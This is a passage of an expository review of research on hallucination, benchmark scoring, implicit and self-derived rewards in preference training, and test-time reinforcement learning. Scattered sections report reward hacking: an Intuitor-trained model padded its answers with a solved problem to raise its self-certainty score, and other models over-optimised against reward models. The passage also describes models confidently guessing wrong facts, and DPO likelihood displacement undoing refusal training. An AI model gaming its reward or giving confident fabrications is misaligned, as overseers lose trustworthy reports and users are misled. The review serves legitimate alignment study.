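err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays with s at 20% and δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a hundred million guarantee 18%.

This version applies only to facts that follow no pattern. A model can often infer that a poet from Budapest wrote in Hungarian, but it cannot infer the poet's birthday. The first bound also covers models that are too simple for their task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should continue with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model treats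 them identically and must be wrong at least half the time across the two.

### How far the bound reaches

Both results rely on the unrealistic assumptions that the training text contains no errors and that its questions resemble the ones people later ask. Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be higher without these assumptions, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework does not use the ordinary sense of truth. It defines a fact as anything the source of documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 version is better because it allows any set of errors, as long as none of them occur in the training text. But that condition rules out imitative falsehoods, which do occur there. Kalai and colleagues mention them under the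 heading of "garbage in, garbage out" but do not treat them formally.

The judge in the theorem is also very limited, because it is only a cut-off on likelihood. If likelihood separated valid text from invalid text perfectly, J would be zero and the bound would predict no errors. Where likelihood separates them badly, the model must generate errors, but it may still be able to recognise some of them in another way. For example, Gekhman and colleagues' model gave "Volvo Buses" almost no chance as an answer but a very high validator score. No such method can help with a birthday that was never in the training text, but the model could still learn to recognise that it is guessing.

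The theorem's bound applies to a calibrated base model, so it does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Post-training can also move an assistant away from calibration, in whichever direction developers reward.

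### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have mostly rewarded guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model never gains by abstaining, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

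Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The instructions would name a confidence level t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being correct can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and at t = 0.9 it costs nine. Kalai and colleagues want this built into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate test for hallucination has little effect while the main ones still reward bluffing.

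The arithmetic is sound, but they argue this part of their case from incentives and did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. A developer could also penalise wrong answers during post-training even if public benchmarks did not, so benchmark scoring can explain only part of the guessing that remains.

### Whether a model's doubts reach its answers

Penalties for guessing help only if something in the model distinguishes a guess from knowledge. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. This is a modest requirement, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anyone's birthday.

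Base models are often well calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. The model only had to reply with A, B, C or D, so its probability wasn't split among different wordings of the same answer, and the likelihood of a letter was a fair measure of its confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that models could also estimate whether their own answers were true. Kalai and colleagues cite this as evidence that a model's replies about its answers and its internal activations both carry information about whether those answers are accurate.

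DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays show how this information can go unused. Someone who saw only one of the dates would have no reason to doubt it, but the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing. Several methods for detecting hallucinations rely on such disagreement. The model had also been explicitly told to reply only if it knew. It lacked what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, which means answering when its chance of being right is above the stated level and otherwise abstaining.

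### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, measures something close to this. A model answers 3,000 factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software, in its own words and without search or other tools. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not how often it is wrong across all questions.

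The leading models differ widely. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers of any model, so learning more facts doesn't by itself stop a model from guessing about the rest.

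The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Readers can use these figures to work out what the rates mean for someone who asks the questions. The values for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its net score of 48 and its rate of 50%.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, of all questions | Correct, among answers either right or wrong |
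|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 79% |

A program can easily get a low rate without knowing anything, since it would score 0% by refusing every question. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate on the previous version of the test, at 1%. The Gemini models are more impressive because they answered about half or more of the questions correctly and still declined most of the ones they would have got wrong.

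So a leading model can guess far less often than many of them do. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, whose bound applies to base models and does not rule out an assistant that abstains. But abstaining may also mean fewer correct answers. Claude Opus 5.5 answered about seven percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon. Some of that difference could come from gaps in Carbon's knowledge, and some from questions it abstained on but would have answered correctly. We can't tell from the published rates how much each contributed.

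Scores on the test have improved quickly. When the firm introduced it in late 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the current version, from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

The test now also counts towards a widely watched ranking in a way that discourages guessing when unsure. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, correct answers on the test make up 10% of the firm's overall index, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. If a model answers half of the questions correctly and declines the other half, one more guess raises its score only if the guess is more than about 50% likely to be right.

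## Can a reward for good behaviour be read off a model's probabilities?

A scoring rule that penalises wrong guesses only works where someone knows the right answer. A request to soften an angry email has no known right answer, so developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Endorsement here mainly means preference. Some researchers argue that the language model's own probabilities already contain a reward. This is true in the sense that, once a model has learned from people's preferences, anyone can calculate a reward from how much the training changed each reply's probability. The stronger claim, that a model trained only to predict text also contains a reward, depends on assuming that people mostly write what is good.

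### How a ratio becomes a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to give each reply y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), so that the difference between two rewards predicts the raters' choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means 73%. Developers then adjust the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a fixed copy from before this stage. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives a reply, and π_ref(y | x) the probability that the reference model gives it. Training maximises the average, over the model's own replies, of

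r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model, because this objective has an exact solution. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the expression into

−β log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator is a reweighted reference model, in which replies with a higher reward count for more. Over all possible replies it adds up to some number Z(x) instead of 1, so dividing it by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution. The average log-ratio between the model and this distribution is smallest when the two are identical, so the best model is

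π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels whenever raters compare two replies to the same prompt. The first term is the implicit reward, which direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses in place of a reward model. DPO adjusts the language model until the implicit reward predicts the raters' choices. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly have more influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

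Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of one reply from 0.2 to 0.4. Its implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069. Another reply rises from 0.001 to 0.01, so its reward is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.230. The second reply is still forty times less likely than the first, but it has the higher reward, and the formula predicts that raters would choose it 54% of the time. The first might be a stock phrase and the second an unusually apt one. The reward reflects how much training raised a reply's probability, so the reply with the higher reward can be the less likely one. The correction by Holtzman and colleagues for common wordings similarly removes the advantage an answer has from being likely anyway.

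The ratio can identify good replies that the model is practically unable to write. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. In each training pair, the preferred reply was a valid route and the other was not. On new pairs, the ratio ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, but the same model produced no valid routes when it had to write them itself.

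Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the ratio can express any reward function, apart from differences that depend only on the prompt. The formula therefore does not limit what the reward favours, and any approval the ratio reflects comes from the preference data. If raters leaned towards familiar wording, for instance, the ratio would reward familiar wording.

### Dropping the reference model

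DPO rewards the ratio, but text generation uses only the model's probabilities. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that in almost half of the training pairs where DPO's implicit reward ranked the preferred reply higher, that reply had the lower average log-likelihood per token.

Their method, SimPO, removes the mismatch by dropping the reference model and using the average log-likelihood itself as the reward:

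r(x, y) = β × log π(y | x) / (number of tokens in y)

This reward is the negative log-perplexity multiplied by β, so a reply with low perplexity has a high reward by definition. SimPO also requires the preferred reply's reward to exceed the other reply's by a set margin. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies with its own. After an adjustment for length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant won 26.0% of these comparisons before training with either method, 40.3% after DPO and 44.7% after SimPO. SimPO also took about 20% less time to run than DPO.

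Dividing by the number of tokens was essential. When Meng and colleagues removed this step for another model, the model's win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and its replies became long and repetitive.

SimPO trains a model on pairs of replies labelled by preference, which makes the preferred replies more likely. In the Llama experiment, the labels came from a separate scoring model that picked the best and worst of five replies. Likelihood agrees with these labels because of the training, so SimPO's success doesn't show that likelihood was already a sign of preference.

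Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, explain what dropping the reference model amounts to. They replace the penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different replies. The best model is then proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the strength of the bonus, and the reward becomes

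r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + α log Z(x)

This is SimPO's reward without two practical additions, the division by length and the margin. DPO's formula would also give this reward if the reference model assigned equal probability to every possible reply. Under that assumption, anything that makes one reply more likely than another counts as approval, including grammar and how common the words are.

Çağatan and Akgün then tried the entropy bonus in online training, in which a model keeps writing new replies and a separate reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise posts. At a learning rate where the ordinary penalty worked well, all three models soon over-optimised: they were optimised for the reward model's score at the expense of actual quality. Slower training kept the smallest and largest models stable, but the middle one never improved on its starting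 point. In the smallest model's stable runs, a version without the entropy bonus did about as well.

These were single runs with small models. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that a model trained with SimPO could exploit its reward in this way, but they didn't see it happen with careful tuning. The two results are compatible, since SimPO trains the model on a fixed set of labelled pairs, which probably limits how far it can drift.

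### The claim that every language model contains a reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward, which they call the endogenous reward, and that developers can extract it without preference data.

Their argument treats writing as a series of decisions. The situation s is the text so far, and the decision a is the next token. Reinforcement learning often uses a Q-function, written Q(s, a), for the reward that a decision earns now plus the rewards expected later. A "soft" Q-function also counts a bonus for entropy. An agent that acts on it picks each token with probability

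π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / (sum of exp(Q(s, a′)/α) over all tokens a′)

A language model turns its logits, the raw scores that it computes for each token, into probabilities with the same formula.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an expert's behaviour to the reward that the expert must have been pursuing. One version looks for the Q-function that makes the expert's observed decisions as probable as possible. If the decisions are the tokens of a training text, this is exactly the objective of next-token prediction. The logits of a trained model are therefore a solution, and Li and colleagues read the reward from them:

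r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), with V(s) = α log (sum of exp(Q(s, a′)/α) over all tokens a′)

Here s′ is the text after the new token. The first equation implies that Q(s, a) equals α log π(a | s) + V(s), so each token earns α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′). When we add up the tokens of a reply, each V is subtracted once and added once, except the one for the prompt. What remains is

r(reply) = α log π(reply | prompt) + V(prompt)

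The endogenous reward of a complete reply is the reply's log-likelihood plus a term that is the same for every reply to that prompt. It has the same form as the reward without a reference model, but it uses no preference data. Li and colleagues accept that a reply that occurs often in the training text will therefore have a higher reward.

### The premise does the work

Inverse reinforcement learning only makes sense if the expert is good at the task. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists near-optimal expert demonstrations among the assumptions behind this result. In the theorems of Li and colleagues, the assumption is that the people who wrote the training text choose their words in the best way for the true reward, allowing for some random variation. Such people produce each reply with a probability proportional to exp(true reward/α). Taking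 logarithms gives

true reward of a reply = α log (probability that the experts write it) + a term for the prompt

So even before it introduces a language model, the theory equates what is good with what people write often. This is the assumption in dispute, and a proof that starts from it cannot support it.

An example from Rafailov and colleagues' explanation of why preference training is needed shows the problem. They want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Suppose half of the writers on a subject repeat the misconception and half correct it, in equally common words. The two replies are then equally likely, so they have the same endogenous reward. If nine writers in ten repeat the misconception, its reward is higher by α log 9. With α at 1, the formula predicts that raters would prefer the misconception 90% of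 the time, which is the share of writers who repeat it.

The theorems limit how much errors in the model can affect the reward. If the model's log-probability for every token is within ε of the experts', the predicted chance that raters prefer one reply to another is off by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the replies in tokens. With α at 1, ε at 0.01 and replies of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.5, so when the predicted chance is 50%, the true chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. The guarantee is therefore only useful for short replies or a very accurate model. A more accurate model also imitates the writers more closely, including their mistakes, as the larger models did with the myths in TruthfulQA.

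The premise is more plausible for a small set of example answers that experts wrote carefully. The theory also covers this case, because developers often begin post-training with next-token prediction on such answers. But the approval then comes from the people who wrote and selected the answers, much as it comes from the raters in DPO.

*LC-ERD* (2026), a later paper on mathematical reasoning, repeats the proof that the logits are a Q-function and concludes that pretraining builds a reward for the logical consistency of the data. But the proof uses only the fact that training maximises likelihood, so it would also hold for a model trained entirely on fallacies.

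### How well the endogenous reward performs

A reward with a doubtful justification may still be useful, and Li and colleagues report good results. They computed the reward with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant model, and tested it on RM-Bench, a collection of paired replies in which one is better. Overall, it gave the better reply the higher score 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for Skywork, the best of four reward models trained on preferences, and 64.6% for asking Qwen whether each reply was good.

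| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 |

The endogenous reward's overall score is due to its results in chat and safety. In maths and code, where the better reply depends more on correctness, it did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The trained reward model wasn't much better in these areas.

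The result is hard to credit to the theory because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained as an assistant, so its probabilities may reflect preferences that developers trained into it. If so, we would expect the good scores for chat and safety, since post-training concentrates on how to address users and when to refuse.

The experiments also weighted the token rewards instead of simply adding them, so the score that performed well isn't the one in the theorem. On RM-Bench, each token's weight is 7% lower than the previous token's, down to a minimum of 3%, so every token after about the fiftieth counts 3% as much as the first. Li and colleagues justify this by the influence that early tokens have on the rest. But with unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, and the score is no longer the reply's log-likelihood. The model's probabilities no longer even determine the score,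 because adding the same number to all the logits at one step changes V but leaves every probability the same.

A further experiment shows that the reward responds to instructions. The test contained replies suited to four fields, such as academic work and entertainment, and a prompt told the model which field's preferences to apply. With the academic prompt, the reward was higher for the right reply in 76.9% of the academic pairs, compared with only 30.4% of the same pairs with the entertainment prompt. Likelihood can thus indicate how well a reply fits a description of what someone wants, which is useful but weaker than indicating whether the reply is good in general.

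Li and colleagues used the endogenous reward to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a fixed copy of the model supplying the reward. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. They compared it only with the untrained model. In their printed example, the untrained model digressed into Python code and the trained one gave a clear solution, so some of the gain may come from staying on task. Other methods reward a model's self-certainty, or how concentrated its next-token probabilities are, and raise similar questions.

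Li and colleagues recognise the main danger, which is that training a model on a reward drawn from its own probabilities may amplify biases from its training text, including false or harmful ones. They suggest combining this endogenous reward with occasional corrections from people or fixed rules. The precaution is sensible, but it means giving up the idea that the reward inside the model is enough.

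They also point out that the validator score is a special case of their formula, with "Yes" as the reply. This makes the theory less informative. For the Volvo B58, the generator and validator scores ranked the same answers differently, yet the theory would count both as the model's reward.

### Rewards that depend on the wording

With real preference data, we no longer need the premise about expert writers. But a reward computed from the probabilities of a reply's own words has another weakness, which Razin and colleagues examined by comparing this implicit reward model with an explicit one. The implicit model uses DPO's log-ratio, while the explicit model computes a single number from the language model's internal representation of the whole prompt and reply. The two can start from the same language model, learn from the same pairs with the same objective, and differ only in the last step.

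In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these replies perfectly. When the researchers replaced the replies with paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

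Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit reward had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards. This is the competition between wordings that Holtzman and colleagues described, here occurring during training. If training makes "Yes, I agree" more likely, much of the extra probability comes from other likely openings such as "Absolutely", and if it makes "No" less likely, other ways of disagreeing become more likely. An explicit reward model avoids this because it represents paraphrases similarly and so gives them similar rewards.

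Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison on ordinary preference data with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each type ranked correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Chat pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
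| Maths | New maths pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward usually did worse when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. The most striking result is in the fifth row, where a reward model that was almost perfect on one set of maths problems fell to chance on another. But in the third row the implicit reward did ten points better, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. So their evidence supports the claim that implicit rewards are fragile when the same content is worded differently, but not that they are worse in general.

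Using a probability as the reward doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. Razin and colleagues also tested a reward model whose reward is the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether a reply is good, and their main conclusions about explicit reward models held for it too. Because the word being scored is always the same, different wordings of a reply don't compete for probability.

### When the preferred reply loses probability

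DPO increases the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected replies, but its objective doesn't require the preferred reply to become more likely. Suppose that training cuts the probability of the preferred reply from 0.2 to 0.1 and that of the rejected reply from 0.1 to 0.01. With β at 0.1, their implicit rewards are −0.069 and −0.230. The preferred reply leads by 0.161, the same as in the earlier example, where both replies became more likely. Here, though, their combined probability has fallen by 0.19, and that probability has gone to replies that no rater saw.

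Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and investigated where the probability goes. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word replies. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless, because most of the gains they note went to variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" was one of the main gainers, so training the model to prefer one negative answer over another made it more likely to agree.

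They explain this by the way a model scores tokens, which is to compare its internal state with a stored vector for each one. DPO pushes that state along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remainder may have little to do with disagreeing, and can happen to point towards "Yes". For longer replies too, the risk is highest when the model represents the preferred and rejected replies similarly.

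The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used direct preference learning to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to replies that complied.

A defender of DPO can answer that displacement is often benign and that better data prevents the worst cases. The paper largely supports this. It introduces a score for how similarly the model represents the two replies in a pair, and removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of refusals. This worked better than adding a term to the objective that directly raises the likelihood of the preferred replies. However, the remedy requires developers to examine the model's internal representations, since comparing the words of the two replies did not identify the harmful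 pairs.

### When a higher likelihood makes replies worse

Developers nevertheless often respond to displacement by adding a term for the likelihood of preferred replies. Meta used one for Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA for Nemotron, partly to keep the replies in the right format. If likelihood were a good sign of endorsement, a model that gave the preferred replies a higher likelihood should also write better replies of its own.

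Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two assistant models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, with DPO and two related methods, at six settings each. They repeatedly measured the average log-likelihood of preferred replies that were not in the training data. Each time, they also had the models answer 433 varied prompts and used a separate reward model to estimate the probability that these answers would beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other assistants.

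Answers were best when the model gave the preferred replies a moderate likelihood. Beyond that point, a higher likelihood was associated with a lower chance of winning a comparison. A curve with a single bend fitted the results about 25% more closely than a straight line. Widening the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected replies didn't reliably improve answers, and very wide gaps were associated with worse ones. The extra likelihood term made little difference to quality unless it changed the likelihood, in which case it could push the model past the best point.

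Shi and colleagues attribute this to variety. Models that gave the preferred replies a somewhat lower likelihood produced more varied text and did better on new prompts. But if the likelihood fell too far, the models began to favour irrelevant tokens or mix languages. This fits the displacement experiments, because a fall in the likelihood of preferred replies can help or harm depending on which other replies become more likely.

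The study is a limited test of endorsement. A reward model scored the answers, so the results reflect people's preferences only indirectly. Quality and likelihood also varied together across training runs, so it is unclear how much one caused the other.

Factual questions were an exception. On two sets of trivia and search-engine questions, models that gave preferred replies a higher likelihood also recalled facts better. This may be because a factual question often has one short right answer, so a model loses little by concentrating its probability on that answer. A request to soften an angry email has many good answers, and a model that puts most of its probability on the ones in its training data has less left for the others.

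## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence or consistency?

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, models that put more probability on the preferred answers were better at recalling facts. Some researchers go further and reward a model for being confident, or for giving the same answer repeatedly, without any information about which answers are right. This often raises test scores at first. But the reward only measures how settled the model is on an answer, so it can reinforce a mistake as easily as a correct answer. Endorsing an answer here mostly means judging it correct, though some of the later experiments concern preferences and political values.

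### Confidence as a reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for its self-certainty. This measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, which would mean the same probability for every token. If the vocabulary has |V| tokens, the self-certainty of one step is

D = −(1/|V|) × Σ log(|V| × P(token)), summed over the vocabulary

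and the self-certainty of an answer is the average of D over all its steps. Imagine a vocabulary of only four tokens. If each has a probability of 0.25, D is zero. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

Unlike likelihood, D does not depend on which token the model goes on to write. In the last case, if the model wrote a token with a probability of 0.01 instead of the favourite, the text would be 97 times less likely, but D would still be 2.08. D also depends heavily on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are, because every token in the vocabulary counts equally. If two tokens have a probability of 0.49 and two have 0.01, D is 1.27. That is about three times the value for the model with a 70% favourite, even though this model favours neither of its top two tokens over the other.

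The argument for rewarding confidence is that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, and that confident answers are more often right. Researchers had already used self-certainty to pick the best of several answers. But picking an answer doesn't change the model, whereas training changes the probabilities used to calculate the reward, so a model can increase its reward by becoming more confident without being right more often.

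For each mathematics problem, Intuitor has the model write seven solutions and computes each one's self-certainty. Training makes solutions with above-average self-certainty for the group more likely and those below the average less likely, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems and compared the result with training on two other rewards, one for matching the known answer and one for matching the model's own most common answer. The table shows the percentage of test questions each version got right.

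| Reward | School maths | Competition maths | Writing code | Predicting what code outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor achieved most of the gain in mathematics without using any answers, and it did best on code, which was not part of the training. A smaller model in the same study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from its own confidence. Before training, it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so it probably learned mainly to give its answers in a usable form. Some of the larger model's improvement may have the same explanation.

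Zhao and colleagues also found that the reward can fail when a fixed copy of the original model computes the self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen in their runs when the current model, which kept changing during training, computed the score.

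### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (2025) trains a model by rewarding its most common answer. The model answers the same question many times. Each solution that reaches the most frequent final answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. A vote among 5 samples picks the wrong answer 68% of the time. With 25 samples the figure is 85%, and with 101 it is 98%, so taking more samples makes the error more reliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for questions with two possible answers. If the right answer has a probability of p, the chance that a vote among m samples differs from the model's most common answer is at most

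exp(−2m × (p − ½)²)

This limit shrinks quickly as m grows, whether p is above or below one half. More samples therefore reduce the noise in the vote, but they can't change which answer the model is most likely to give.

Suppose we now train the model on this vote, with enough samples that the wrong answer always wins. Under the formula that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO, the best model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1 and each round starts from the previous round's model, the odds in favour of the wrong answer rise by a factor of about 2.72 per round.

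| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 0.97 |

Anyone who monitored only the reward would see steady improvement. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows over successive rounds.

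If the right answer had started at 60%, the same arithmetic would have raised it to 97%. The effect on a whole test therefore depends on how often the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a test has 100 questions, the model splits 60% to 40% between two answers on each, and the more common answer is right on 70 of them. The model's accuracy starts at 54% and approaches 70% as training continues. This is a substantial gain, but taking a majority vote among the untrained model's answers would have produced it too, and training makes the model almost certain to answer the other 30 questions wrongly.

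Real training can do better than this example. *TTRL* reports that a trained model can be more accurate than the vote it learned from. The example treats each question separately, but a real model can learn a method on one problem that helps with others. A mistaken method could presumably spread in the same way.

The vote also discards how close the result was, since 60 votes out of 100 produce the same label as 99. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this loss, and several methods take the margin into account. Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates on questions where the vote is close, and their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only if it meets strict criteria. Such methods help when the vote is close, but not when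 a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a decisive wrong majority can look highly reliable, and that correcting it generally requires information from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds such information by checking answers with an external tool.

### Gains that reverse

The gains from confidence rewards may not last. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty, low entropy and average log-likelihood per token as rewards over 80 training steps. The last is also SimPO's reward, but here no labelled preferences direct it. *No Free Lunch* proves, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards reduce the variety of a model's output. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics with the self-certainty reward.

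| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (assistant) | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The base model improved for about 20 steps and then fell below its starting point, while the assistant declined from the start. Only the model with extensive mathematical training kept improving. Qwen2.5-3B's training collapsed before step 20 with the log-likelihood reward. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 58.7% to 70.4% with the same reward, then fell to 66.5%.

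Zhang and colleagues traced the early gain of Qwen2.5-3B to formatting. The test counts an answer only if the model puts it in a box. Before training, the model reached the right answer to 291 problems but failed to box 31 of them, so it received credit for 260. After 20 steps, it reached the right answer to only 289, but its credit rose to 288 because it boxed nearly all of them. By step 40, it reached the right answer to only 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its detailed counts show that this is the number of wrong answers.) The assistant could already follow the format, which would explain why it had nothing to gain.

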